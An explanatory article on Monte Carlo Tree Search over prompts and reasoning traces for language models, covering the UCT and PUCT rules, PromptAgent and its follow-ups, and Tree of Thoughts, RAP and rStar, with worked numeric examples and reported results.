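# Monte Carlo Tree Search over Prompts and Reasoning Traces: How It Works and Where It Has Been Applied

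## What are Monte Carlo Tree Search and gradient-free optimisation?

Monte Carlo Tree Search (MCTS) is a search method that grows a tree of options and uses the scores of earlier trials to decide which branch to try next. Researchers developed it for board games, especially Go, which has too many lines of play for a computer to examine them all. In the 2020s, other researchers applied it to large language models, which write text by predicting it a piece at a time. In this setting, the options are different wordings of an instruction or different steps in an answer, and the aim is to improve the model's output without changing the model itself.

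### Prompts, reasoning traces and weights

A prompt is the text a model receives, usually an instruction and a question. A reasoning trace is the series of steps the model writes on the way to an answer. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how probable each next piece of text is given the text so far. Anyone can read and rewrite a prompt or a trace, but weights are opaque even to experts, and the companies behind the strongest models mostly keep them private.

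Training sets the weights. The developer gives the model an example, measures how wrong its prediction was (a number known as the loss), and computes the gradient: for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved a little. Each weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss per unit change in that weight)

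Training repeats this step over millions of examples. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, used both training and search. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained one of its networks on 30 million positions from human games, adjusting the weights slightly each time to make the human's move more probable. The trained network correctly predicted the human's move in 57% of positions it had not seen. During a match, the weights stayed fixed and AlphaGo used tree search to choose its moves.

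Gradient-free optimisation improves a system using only its outputs and their scores, without computing how to adjust its weights. Someone who reaches a model only through an API (an interface that takes text in and sends text back, for a fee per call) can't compute a gradient, because that requires the weights. They can still change the prompt, look at the output and score it. *PromptAgent* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), an early system for tree search over prompts, gives the usual conditions as API access and a limited set of training examples. People who have the weights can also use other methods, such as a "soft prompt", a string of trained numbers that stands in for words and that an ordinary text API won't accept.

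Gradient-free optimisation relies on scores, which carry much less information than gradients. A gradient gives a direction for changing every weight, but an accuracy of 62% doesn't show which sentence of the prompt to change, or how. The searcher therefore has to propose variants and test them. Every test costs money, and with a budget of a few hundred tests, the choice of which variant to test next matters a lot.

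### One round of the search on a small tree

Suppose a company wants a model to send each customer complaint to the right department. It has a batch of complaints whose correct department it already knows, so it scores each prompt by the share of these complaints that the model sends to the right place. Each point in the tree, called a node, holds a prompt. The root holds the starting prompt, and the three nodes below it hold rewrites of that prompt, A, B and C. Some of these have rewrites of their own.

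After ten trials, A has had six visits with a mean score of 0.70, B has had three with a mean of 0.60, and C has had one, which scored 0.50. Visits to rewrites of A count as visits to A. The next round has four phases.

Selection starts at the root and moves down the tree. At each level, it picks the child that ranks highest under a rule that favours both high average scores and few visits. Suppose it picks A and then A2, a rewrite below A that scored 0.80 in its only test. A2 has no children yet, so selection stops there.

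Expansion adds a child to A2. A language model writes the child, which might be the text of A2 plus a line about complaints that concern two departments.

Simulation estimates the new node's value. In a board game, the program plays from the new position to the end of the game, choosing moves at random or by some quick method, and records who won. Each such trial is called a rollout. For a half-finished reasoning trace, the model can write the rest of the answer and a checker can mark it. For a prompt, the obvious test is to run it on the labelled complaints. Suppose it scores 0.90.

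Backpropagation carries that 0.90 back up the path. A2 moves from one visit averaging 0.80 to two averaging 0.85, A from six at 0.70 to seven at 0.73, and the root from ten at 0.65 to eleven at 0.67. B and C keep their averages. In neural network training, "backpropagation" refers to computing gradients, but this step computes none. "Backup" is the less confusing term for the rule by which a new score changes the values of the nodes above it.

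The next round then starts from the root with the updated numbers. When the budget runs out, there is more than one sensible choice of what to return. AlphaGo plays the most visited move, which guards against choosing a move because of one lucky score. Wang and colleagues take the best prompt on the path with the highest reward.

### The UCT rule and what its constant does

The best-known rule for the selection phase is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". For each child it computes

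UCT = Q + c × √(ln N / n)

where Q is the child's mean score, n is the number of visits to the child, N is the number of visits to its parent, and ln is the natural logarithm. The user picks the constant c. The first term favours whatever has scored well so far, which the literature calls exploitation. The second is a bonus for having had few visits, and it stands for exploration. Here are the three children of the root before the round above, when N was 10:

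| Child | Visits | Mean score | √(ln N / n) | UCT with c = 0.1 | UCT with c = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.70 | 0.62 | **0.76** | 2.25 |
| B | 3 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 2.79 |
| C | 1 | 0.50 | 1.52 | 0.65 | **4.29** |

With c at 0.1, the bonus is too small to matter, and the search selects A for its high average. Raising c to 2.5 makes the bonus outweigh the averages, so the search selects C, which it has rarely visited. The choice switches from A to C at about c = 0.22.

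But if C scores 0.50 on its next two visits as well, its bonus shrinks and B overtakes it by 2.88 to 2.78. A large c therefore spreads the trials fairly evenly, while a c near zero gives most of them to whichever option has the highest average. If c were zero, C would not be tried again unless the averages of both A and B fell below 0.50, even if C's single score had been unluckily low.

No single value of c suits every problem, because the effect of the bonus depends on the size and noise of the scores. Wang and colleagues define a node's value as the sum of rewards along the path below it, so their values can be well above 1 and the same bonus has less influence. Their c of 2.5 is therefore less extreme than it looks in the table.

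### Where the method came from

*Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Coulom, 2006) gave the method its name. Go programs already judged positions by playing random games from them, and some saved time by permanently discarding moves that looked bad. This can discard a good move before the search finds the strong follow-up that justifies it. Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, gave poor-looking moves fewer simulations but never ruled them out. It won the gold medal for Go on the small 9×9 board at the 11th Computer Olympiad. It still lost most of its games against the established program GNU Go, but its win rate rose from 25% with four minutes per game to 36% with sixteen.

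Coulom also compared ways to pass scores up the tree. Averaging them underestimates a node's value, because the average includes the bad moves the search tried before finding the good one. Taking the maximum overestimates it, because the move with the top score is often just the luckiest. After 128 simulations, the maximum was too high by 37 points of Go score on average, while the mean was too low by about 3. After 262,144 simulations, both errors were under one point. Searches with language models usually run far fewer simulations than that, so their scores are more vulnerable to luck.

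UCT dates from the same year. In *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, Kocsis and Szepesvári treated every node as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts wants to find the best one while losing as little as possible on the others. An existing rule for that problem, UCB1, is the formula above with c at about 1.41 for payouts between 0 and 1. In a tree, however, the payouts drift, because the scores from a node improve as the search below it improves. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the rule still works despite this drift if the constant is suitable, and that the chance of choosing a wrong move at the root approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

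That guarantee is of limited use for language models. It applies only in the long run, and in the paper's own tests on artificial games, the number of rounds needed grew roughly with the square root of the number of possible lines of play. Wang and colleagues ran 12 rounds. The proof also assumes a fixed list of actions at each node. Nobody can list every possible prompt, so the search can at most converge on the best variant that a language model proposed.

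In Go, however, Monte Carlo methods had transformed computer play by 2012, according to Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues. A game of Go lasts about 150 moves, with about 250 legal moves per position. In AlphaGo, Silver and colleagues added two neural networks to make the search smaller. A policy network proposed likely moves, which kept the tree narrow, and a value network estimated who was winning, which let the tree stay shallow. AlphaGo scored each new position by combining the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, and weighting the two equally worked better than using either alone. The program won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, and in October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none.

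### PUCT: adding the model's own opinion

UCT starts out knowing nothing about the options. AlphaGo's policy network did know something, and its selection rule, a form of PUCT, puts that knowledge into the bonus:

PUCT = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

P is the prior, the probability that the network assigned to the move before any search. For a language model, P can be the model's own probability for the next reasoning step. In the same tree, if c is 1 and the priors for A, B and C are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the values are 0.79, 1.15 and 0.66, so the search selects B. UCT could not have selected B at that point for any value of c.

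Besides adding the prior, PUCT makes the bonus grow with the square root of N, rather than the square root of log N as in UCT, and shrink faster as a child is visited more. Researchers generally assume that PUCT's designers found this formula by experiment, according to *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Weichart, 2025). A theoretical justification came only in 2020, but PUCT is the standard choice in programs descended from AlphaGo.

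A good prior saves trials, but one that wrongly gives a strong option a tiny P wastes them, because that option gets almost no bonus. Silver and colleagues trained two policy networks for AlphaGo, one that imitated human moves and a stronger one trained further by self-play. The weaker network worked better as the prior in the search. They guessed that this was because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while the stronger network had learned to favour a single best one.

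### Simpler searches, and two things to search for

Several alternatives to MCTS use less compute. Greedy search takes the best-scoring option at each step and never goes back. Beam search keeps the best few options at each level and drops the rest. Best-of-N draws N independent answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Unlike greedy and beam search, MCTS can return to options it passed over earlier. If the branch under A starts to score poorly, its average falls and the search tries B next. But each round of MCTS has to wait for the scores from earlier rounds, whereas best-of-N can draw all its answers at once.

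Any of these methods can search over prompts or reasoning traces. Prompt search looks for an instruction that works across many inputs of one task, as in the complaints example. Trace search works on the steps, or on whole drafts, of the answer to one question. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey, *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, that a score in trace search guides the search on a single problem and does not change the model's parameters. The search starts from scratch for each new question.

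Prompt search and trace search therefore require very different amounts of computation. If a prompt search takes 5,000 model calls and the company then handles 100,000 complaints with the winning prompt, the search adds a twentieth of a call per complaint, plus a little extra computation on each one if the new prompt is longer than the old. For trace search on mathematics and logic, Wei and colleagues list 16 to 128 rollouts per problem as typical. Even at 16, 100,000 questions would need 1.6 million rollouts.

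The two searches also need different kinds of scoring. A prompt search runs in advance on examples with known answers. A trace search runs on a question whose answer is unknown, so it needs another way to score traces, such as unit tests for code, and many questions have no reliable check. Where a check exists, trace search can adapt its effort to the individual case, while a prompt has to be a compromise across every complaint the company will receive.

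## How does tree search improve a prompt?

In the complaints example, a language model wrote each new prompt, and one of its rewrites added a line about complaints that concern two departments. The old prompt and its accuracy would not have been enough to show that this line was needed, so PromptAgent, the system built by Wang and colleagues, gives the model some examples that the current prompt got wrong. The tree search then selects which rewritten prompts to develop further.

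### From an error to a new prompt

PromptAgent uses two models. The base model does the task, and the search is meant to improve its answers. The optimiser model rewrites the prompt based on the base model's mistakes. In the main experiments, the base model was GPT-3.5 and the optimiser was the stronger GPT-4, both from OpenAI.

Wang and colleagues describe the search as a Markov decision process, which models a series of choices where each action moves a system from one state to another and earns a reward. The state is the current prompt, and the action is written feedback on a batch of errors. The transition rewrites the prompt in response to that feedback. The reward is the new prompt's score on held-out examples, which is accuracy for most tasks.

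To create a new node, PromptAgent goes through four steps:

1. The program draws five labelled training examples and runs the base model on them with the current prompt. If all five answers are right, it draws again until it finds an error.
2. The optimiser receives the prompt and the errors, each with the base model's response and the correct answer. It explains why the prompt led to each mistake and lists what could be better.
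3. The optimiser then receives this feedback along with the errors and the earlier prompts on the same branch, and writes a new prompt.
4. The program runs the base model with the new prompt on a separate set of examples, 150 by default, and records the score.

The written feedback guides changes to the prompt somewhat as a gradient guides training, because an explanation of a few errors usually suggests which part to change. Wang and colleagues took this idea from Pryzant and colleagues, who called such feedback a "textual gradient" and combined it with beam search.

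The feedback can also mislead, because it comes from so few examples. Wang and colleagues noticed that some of it added details to the prompt that suited one example but not the rest of the task. Their main argument for using a tree is that when this happens, the search can return to an earlier prompt and try feedback from a different batch.

### How the search differs from textbook MCTS

PromptAgent selects a node with the UCT rule, then runs what is in effect a greedy search from that node. A prompt, unlike a half-finished board game, is complete at every stage, so PromptAgent can test each one. Its simulation phase is unusual because it repeats the expansion step. It creates three children, scores them all, moves to the best one and expands that in turn, until it reaches a depth limit or a stopping rule applies. All of these prompts stay in the tree. With three children per level and a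 limit of eight levels, the first round can add 24 prompts, whereas a textbook round adds a single node.

From the third level down, a path ends if its newest prompt scores below the average of its parent's and the root's scores, or if it outscores every prompt found so far.

PromptAgent also calculates Q differently from the textbook method, by summing the scores from a node down to the end of the path and averaging those sums over the rounds.

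As a side effect, a long path of weaker prompts can get a higher Q than a short path of better ones. Suppose that path A contains prompts scoring 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, and stops there because 0.80 is a new record. Path B runs through eight prompts that all score 0.60. A's first node gets a Q of 2.25 and B's gets 4.8. If these were the only two branches and B's average stayed the same, a search using the UCT formula with c at 2.5 would return to B in every round until the twelfth.

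The final choice avoids this problem because PromptAgent takes its prompt from the path with the highest average score, which here is A. So the summing affects where the search explores more than which existing prompt it returns. The rule can exclude the highest-scoring prompt in the tree if the rest of its path scored badly, which gives some protection against a lucky score.

For each task, Wang and colleagues tried trees with depth limits of four, six and eight, and kept the one with the best rewards. When they lowered c from 2.5 to 1, the search followed only one path, and when they raised it to 4, almost every round started a new path. Both results are consistent with Q being calculated from sums of rewards, because those sums can differ by whole points.

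Wang and colleagues also varied the number of rounds on three tasks. Increasing it from eight to the usual 12 gained between five and 12 correct answers per task. Increasing it again to 16 lost one correct answer on each of two tasks and three on the other. They attribute these losses to overfitting, but losses this small could also be due to chance.

### A prompt for finding disease names

One of the twelve test tasks, NCBI, is to extract disease names from sentences in biomedical research. The score is F1, which combines the share of extracted names that are correct with the share of true names that the model finds. The search started from a human-written prompt: "Extract the disease or condition from the sentence, if any is mentioned." With this prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 0.521. One of its errors was to return "c2 deficiency gene" as the disease in a sentence about the gene behind a condition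 called C2 deficiency.

GPT-4's first round of feedback was that the base model confused diseases with related genes and should account for abbreviations and other variants of a name. The next prompt included both points, and F1 rose to 0.609.

The second revision extended the warning about genes to cover proteins and biological pathways. It also added that "locus" refers to a position in the genome and is not part of a disease's name. After this revision, the F1 score was 0.622.

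The third revision came after the base model listed PAH, a gene, as a disease. The new prompt gave PAH and inheritance patterns such as "autosomal dominant" as examples of what to leave out. By this point the prompt also had instructions to include broad categories of disease as well as specific ones, to avoid guessing at diseases from other technical terms, and to return an empty list if the model found none. This final version scored 0.645.

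The first revision produced 0.088 of the total gain of 0.124. The other two added 0.013 and 0.023, which are small enough that they may be partly luck on a test of 940 sentences. On another of the twelve tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another, average scores similarly rose over the first three levels of the tree and then levelled off.

Some of the gain was possible without adding biological knowledge to the prompt. Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), an earlier method, produced "If any disease or condition is mentioned in the sentence, extract it." This prompt has almost the same content as the starting prompt in a different word order, yet it scored 0.576. That improvement is nearly half of what PromptAgent gained with its definitions and exceptions.

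PromptAgent's largest improvement came on a task about naming a shape from its drawing commands, where accuracy rose from 0.227 to 0.670. The final prompt explains what each command does and that a "move" command in the middle of a path doesn't always start a new figure. Other prompts are less tidy. The one for questions about a table of penguins is a few hundred words long and mixes useful instructions with vague ones, such as to stay "nimble-footed". Wang and colleagues suggest that later research could compress such prompts without losing accuracy.

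### Results on twelve tasks

Wang and colleagues tested PromptAgent on six tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems on which earlier models did poorly, as well as three biomedical tasks and three general language tasks. They compared it with human-written prompts, with chain-of-thought prompts, which contain examples with the reasoning written out, and with APE, which uses a model to infer an instruction from sample inputs and answers. In this comparison, APE generated 100 candidates for most tasks, kept the best five, generated 50 more from those and returned the best one, without examining errors.

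These are results from 2023, on a model that is now several generations old:

| Prompt | BIG-Bench Hard | Biomedical | General language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.513 | 0.526 | 0.658 |
| Chain of thought | 0.707 | 0.531 | 0.699 |
| APE | 0.690 | 0.582 | 0.778 |
| PromptAgent | **0.802** | **0.655** | **0.868** |

PromptAgent had the best score on 11 of the 12 tasks. The exception was counting objects, where chain of thought reached 0.960 and PromptAgent 0.860.

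On BIG-Bench Hard, Wang and colleagues improved on human prompts, chain of thought and APE by 28.9, 9.5 and 11.2 percentage points, or about 56%, 13% and 16% in relative terms. They mistakenly call the percentage-point differences "relative" improvements.

Some of PromptAgent's wins rest on very few questions. It scored 0.750 to APE's 0.700 on judging the similarity of biomedical sentences, but the test set had 40 items, so the lead is a difference of two answers. The evidence is stronger where the test set was large. On 1,000 sentences to classify as subjective or objective, PromptAgent scored 0.806 and APE 0.696.

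To test whether the search was only copying GPT-4's greater knowledge into the prompt, Wang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to optimise its own prompts on three tasks. F1 on disease names still rose from 0.521 to 0.615, compared with 0.645 when GPT-4 wrote the prompts. Across the three tasks, GPT-3.5 achieved between 60% and 80% of GPT-4's improvement. A stronger optimiser helps, but a model can correct many of its own errors when they are shown alongside the right answers.

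### Using the prompts on other models

A company that spends money on a prompt search would like to keep the result when it changes models. Wang and colleagues took the prompts they had found for GPT-3.5 and gave them to GPT-4 and to PaLM 2, a weaker model from Google, without any further search. These are the averages over all 12 tasks:

| Model | Human-written | APE | PromptAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
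| GPT-3.5 | 0.552 | 0.685 | 0.776 |
| GPT-4 | 0.759 | 0.762 | 0.839 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.441 |

On GPT-4, PromptAgent's prompts beat both the human prompts and APE's on nine tasks, tied for first on two, and lost on one that GPT-4 had already nearly solved. APE's prompts lost almost all of their advantage over the human ones. On disease names, APE's prompt scored 0.428, below the human prompt's 0.588, while PromptAgent's long prompt scored 0.697. A definition of what counts as a disease helps any model that can follow it, whereas a lucky choice of wording may only suit the model it was found on.

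Even so, PromptAgent's lead over the human prompts shrank from 22 points on GPT-3.5 to 8 on GPT-4. GPT-4 probably would have done some of what the prompts specified anyway. A search run on GPT-4 itself might have produced a larger gain, but Wang and colleagues didn't report one.

PaLM 2 had trouble with the long prompts. They scored highest on seven of the 12 tasks, but on sorting questions by type, accuracy fell from 0.380 with the human prompt to 0.230. Searching again with PaLM 2 as the base model helped on one of the two tasks that allow a direct comparison. On CB, a small test of whether one statement follows from another, PaLM 2 scored 0.839 with the prompt from this new search and 0.732 with the one from the GPT-3.5 search. On the biomedical sentence pairs, both prompts scored 0.600.

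Scores on the penguin task differ between the paper's experiments. In the main results, PromptAgent scores 0.873 and APE 0.797, but in the transfer test they score 0.797 and 0.747 with the same base model. Wang and colleagues explain that they slightly changed some prompts, including the one for this task, because PaLM 2 kept returning empty answers. In a third experiment, on the constant c, PromptAgent scores only 0.700 with its default settings. The gap between its highest and lowest scores is about 14 of the 79 test questions. The optimiser's suggestions are partly random, so two searches with identical settings can end with different prompts. Wang and colleagues give one score per task and no range over repeated searches, so it is hard to tell how much of a small lead would remain in a second run.

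### A fake-news detector with a memory

*Dynamic Analysis and Adaptive Discriminator for Fake News Detection* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2024) adapted PromptAgent to judge whether posts and news stories are true. The base models were versions of Meta's Llama with 8 billion weights, and GPT-3.5 was the optimiser. The posts came from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and the stories came from GossipCop, an English-language collection of celebrity news.

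Their main addition was a memory. In PromptAgent, the optimiser sees the errors from the latest batch and the earlier prompts on the branch, but not the feedback that led to those prompts. Su and colleagues store the feedback from many past errors and have a model condense it into a short list of causes and suggestions. Every request for a new prompt then includes this list, so the rewrite has to take account of a long record of mistakes. They also ask for paraphrases of the best new prompt and keep whichever version scores highest. With the language model alone judging the stories, the accuracies were:

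| Prompt | Weibo | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.646 | 0.719 |
| Tree search | 0.662 | 0.672 |
| Tree search with memory | 0.692 | 0.759 |
| Tree search with memory and paraphrases | 0.704 | 0.777 |

On GossipCop, plain tree search produced a worse prompt than the one it started from. Su and colleagues blame details taken from individual examples, and the prompt supports this explanation, since it includes instructions to consider promotional strategies in the entertainment industry and trends in reality television. The prompt produced by tree search with memory uses broader questions, such as whether the story is detailed and plausible and whether someone might have a motive to invent it.

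The improvement on GossipCop is less impressive than it looks. About 80% of its stories are real, so a program that always answered "real" would be more accurate than any of these prompts. The gain of about six points on Weibo means more because Weibo has equal numbers of real and fake posts.

In the complete detector, the language model only writes a comment on each story, and a trained classifier weighs that comment together with the story's text and image. Replacing the human prompt with the optimised one raised the detector's accuracy from 0.927 to 0.932 on Weibo and from 0.896 to 0.902 on GossipCop. Most of the language model's improvement from the search disappeared once other evidence was available. Detection of fake stories on GossipCop improved somewhat more, with F1 rising from 0.706 to 0.734.

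### How much is the tree, and how much the feedback?

*Efficient Prompt Optimisation for Legal Text Classification with Proxy Prompt Evaluator* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that separates the effect of the feedback from that of the scores. It used PromptAgent's search to find unfair clauses in online platforms' terms of service. The base model was again a Llama model with 8 billion weights, and the first prompt asked only whether a clause was fair or unfair to the consumer.

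Only about one clause in nine is unfair, so Lee and colleagues used macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for fair and unfair clauses with equal weight. The starting prompt scored 0.53, and a search guided by macro F1 on 200 examples raised the score to 0.74. When they repeated the search with random numbers in place of the scores, so that the tree had no information about which prompts were better, the result was still 0.67.

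If the starting prompt had the same legal background text as the others, as the paper implies but doesn't quite state, about two thirds of the improvement came from rewriting the prompt in response to errors. The other third came from knowing which rewrites had worked. This was one task with a small model, and any sensible addition could improve a very bare first prompt a lot. But the result fits the disease-name example, where the first piece of feedback produced most of the improvement.

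### Tests on newer models

*Tree-of-Prompts* (Kim, Garg and colleagues) repeated the comparison between PromptAgent and APE with GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2-3B as base models and GPT-4o as the optimiser. On the five tasks that also appear in the original paper, PromptAgent's average lead over APE fell from 12 points with GPT-3.5 to 2.7 with GPT-4o-mini and 4.6 with the much smaller Llama model.

The two papers differ in more than the base model, so their figures are only roughly comparable. Still, GPT-4o-mini had less room to improve, since it already averaged 0.743 with a plain task description. PromptAgent raised that average to 0.882. More than half of the gain came from the shape-naming task, where accuracy rose from 0.465 to 0.890. Accuracy on judging causes rose from 0.680 to 0.700.

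Kim and colleagues also found a limit that applies to any search for a single prompt. In one of their tasks, the model must answer a request by calling the right function from a list, but no function fits about a fifth of the requests, and the model should decline those. On these requests, PromptAgent's accuracy was 0.784, hardly better than the 0.781 of a human-written prompt. Scoring prompts by overall accuracy favours those that work on most requests, and advice that helps with ordinary requests may not help a model recognise when to decline.

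Their own system sorts the training examples into groups that need different advice, refines a prompt for each group, and has the model choose among the finished prompts when a new request arrives. This raised accuracy on the unanswerable requests to 0.848 and on the others from 0.891 to 0.903, but the model has to make an extra decision for every request.

*Revisiting Prompt Optimization with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that two models that reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, gained substantially from optimised prompts. With those prompts, they also outperformed two conventional models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Both results held even when the training set was extremely small. Each of the four models served as both base model and optimiser in PromptAgent's search. The task was event extraction, which means finding the words in a text that signal an event and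 identifying who or what took part. It depends on detailed guidelines about what counts as an event, and a model can't work them out by reasoning alone. The result may therefore not extend to mathematics problems, where the question already contains everything the model needs.

*UPA* (2026) describes a tree search over prompts for tasks that have no labelled answers. The program compares the outputs of two prompts and records which is better. It skips multi-step simulation, on the grounds that further rewrites add little information without correct answers to check them against. In each round, the program writes one new prompt, compares it and passes the result up the tree, which is closer to the textbook method than PromptAgent's long greedy descents.

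## How does tree search improve the reasoning in a single answer?

A language model writes its answer from left to right and normally doesn't go back, so one bad early step can ruin the rest. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. When GPT-4 wrote out its steps, about 60% of its attempts had already failed after the first step. Trace search keeps other first steps available and returns to them when later steps go badly.

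Tree of Thoughts and four MCTS methods (RAP, LATS, rStar and MCTSr) date from 2023 and 2024. Their scores are out of date because the methods ran on models that are now several generations old. The designs have lasted better, and the 2026 survey by Wei and colleagues still lists RAP and LATS as reference methods for agents.

### Tree of Thoughts: judging each step at once

Yao and colleagues split each puzzle into three steps, one per equation. With the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, a first step might be 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. At each level, GPT-4 proposed possible next steps and rated each one "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", according to whether the remaining numbers could still make 24. The program collected three ratings per candidate and kept the best five candidates, which makes this a beam search. For crosswords, the program instead followed the most promising path until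 the model rated it hopeless, then backed up one step.

Tree search solved 74% of 100 fairly hard puzzles, while a single chain of thought solved 4%. Part of the difference comes from having more attempts. Chain of thought reached 49% when a puzzle counted as solved if any of 100 chains was right. A tree that kept only one candidate per level solved 45%.

This method's weakness is that it judges each step once and never revises the judgment. *Tree of Thoughts* relies on quick trials and common sense about size, which can be wrong. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) prints a judging prompt with worked examples for the model to imitate. In one of them, the numbers are 5, 7 and 8. Two quick trials give 20 and 21, and the example concludes that 24 is "likely" because the numbers are in a reasonable range. But no combination of 5, 7 and 8 makes 24. A search that keeps this branch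 fails only at the last step, and the method has no way to use that failure to correct the earlier choice.

MCTS can do this through its backup step, but Yao and colleagues left MCTS for future work. More recently, *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reports a search that solves 81% of Game of 24 puzzles using about 15,300 tokens (pieces of words), fewer than Tree of Thoughts needs. It uses fewer partly because it can stop as soon as it reaches 24, whereas Tree of Thoughts works through the tree level by level.

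### A wrong first step in the Game of 24

Suppose the model is given the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13 again and proposes two first steps. Step A is 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13. Step B is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Step A is a dead end, though that is hard to see at a glance.

Suppose the model's first impression is 0.80 for A and 0.60 for B, and the program counts each impression as one visit. After that, a rollout scores 1 if it makes 24 and 0 if it doesn't. With c at 0.5, the UCT rule gives these values:

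| | A: visits | A: mean | A: UCT | B: visits | B: mean | B: UCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before round 1 | 1 | 0.80 | **1.22** | 1 | 0.60 | 1.02 |
| Before round 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.60 | **1.12** |
| After round 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 2 | 0.80 | **1.22** |

In round 1, the search selects A. The model adds 13 + 13 = 26 as a new node below it, and the rollout finishes with 26 − 10 = 16, which scores 0. The backup then halves A's mean to 0.40.

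In round 2, B is ahead. The model adds 10 − 4 = 6, and the rollout finishes with 4 × 6 = 24. The program can check this result, so it stops. A Tree of Thoughts search that kept only its top candidate would have kept A and failed.

### What a node can hold

In Go, a node is a board position, but in a search over text, the designer has to decide how much each node should contain. Wei and colleagues sort the existing methods by that choice.

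A node can hold a partial trace, meaning the question and every step so far. Its score can then take the whole argument into account, including, for instance, a contradiction between steps two and six. However, the tree grows quickly, and five options at each of eight steps produce 390,625 complete traces. An unfinished trace also has no answer to check, so the search needs either a rollout to the end or a model that can score unfinished work.

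A node can also hold just the current state and the next step. In a word problem, the state might be the quantities worked out so far. This makes scoring simpler, because the scorer only has to judge whether the step makes sense from that state. The tree still branches as much as before, and the method depends on the state containing everything that matters. If an earlier step was wrong, the error may no longer be visible in the state.

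A node can instead hold a complete draft of the answer, with each edge representing a rewrite. This tree needs only a few nodes, and the program can score each one as a finished answer. But each node requires generating a full answer, and its score doesn't show which line is wrong, so the search also needs a written criticism to guide the next draft.

In all three kinds of tree, adding a step to a trace has only one possible result, which is the old text plus that step. Wei and colleagues call such transitions deterministic. This is an advantage over most reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, because there the same action can have several outcomes and a planner has to allow for them. A robot that reaches for a cup, for example, may pick it up or knock it over. Chance does affect which step the model writes, but once the step is in the tree, the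 program can return to it by pasting the stored text back into the prompt. Rollouts from the same node still differ, since the model may continue in another way each time, so a single rollout is weak evidence of a node's value.

### RAP: predicting where each step leads

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Reasoning via Planning (RAP), which uses the same language model to propose the next step and to predict the state that the step leads to. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking coloured blocks in a required order, a step is a move such as picking up the orange block, and the state describes where every block is. In a word problem, a step is a sub-question, and the predicted state adds its answer to the previous state.

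RAP selects its path with UCT. An untried step starts with a quick score from the model as its value, much as in the Game of 24 example. At the end of the path, the model proposes several steps and predicts the state after each. The simulation repeats this, always following the step with the highest immediate reward, until the problem ends. The program stores each predicted state and treats it as fixed, so if a prediction is wrong, everything below it in the tree is based on that error.

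For word problems, the backup rule is

Q = the highest value, over all paths continuing from the step, of the average reward per step

Averaging rewards along a path prevents long paths from scoring well just because they are long, which is the problem with PromptAgent's sums. Taking the highest value means that one good path is enough for the search to keep favouring a step. Hao and colleagues usually got the best results by taking the final answer from the path in the round that earned the highest reward.

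They tested RAP on 201 Blocksworld puzzles with LLaMA-33B, an open model from Meta. These are the shares solved in 2023, grouped by the minimum number of moves:

| Method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, chain of thought | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA-33B, any of ten chains correct | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA-33B, RAP with 20 rounds | **1.00** | **0.88** | **0.42** |
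| GPT-4, chain of thought | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.40 |

Blocksworld suits tree search because an early move can make the goal unreachable. In one puzzle, chain-of-thought reasoning put the orange block on the red one straight away, which met one goal but blocked the other. RAP made the same mistake in its first rounds and then tried something else.

The program also gave RAP help that the chains of thought did not have, by offering it only legal moves and rewarding it for each goal condition that the predicted state met. Legal moves alone were not enough, because in a test of different rewards, the success rate was 0.88 with the standard rewards and 0.02 with none.

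On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the advantage was smaller. RAP with ten rounds got 48.6% right, and a majority vote over ten independent chains got 46.8%. Pooling the answers from RAP's rounds raised its score to 51.6%. A round of RAP takes many more model calls than a single chain, because the model proposes several sub-questions at each step and answers them repeatedly to measure its confidence. With the same computation as RAP, the majority vote could have used many more than ten chains.

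### rStar: more kinds of step, and a second opinion

Qi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Reasoning Makes Smaller LLMs Stronger Problem-Solvers*, argued that RAP's trees were too uniform, since the only possible step was another sub-question. In their system, rStar, the model continues from the full trace so far and has five kinds of step to choose from. It can:

- write one more step;
- write all the remaining steps;
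- ask and answer a sub-question;
- answer the last sub-question again, reasoning it through;
- restate the question as a list of conditions.

On 200 GSM8K questions, having all five raised accuracy from 70.5% to 75.0%, a difference of nine questions.

rStar selects nodes with UCT and runs 32 rollouts per question. It gives unfinished traces no score of their own, because small models proved nearly random at judging their own steps. A finished trace scores according to how far the model's sampled answers agree on its result. The backup adds this score to every node on the path, and UCT divides the total by the number of visits, so the search works with averages.

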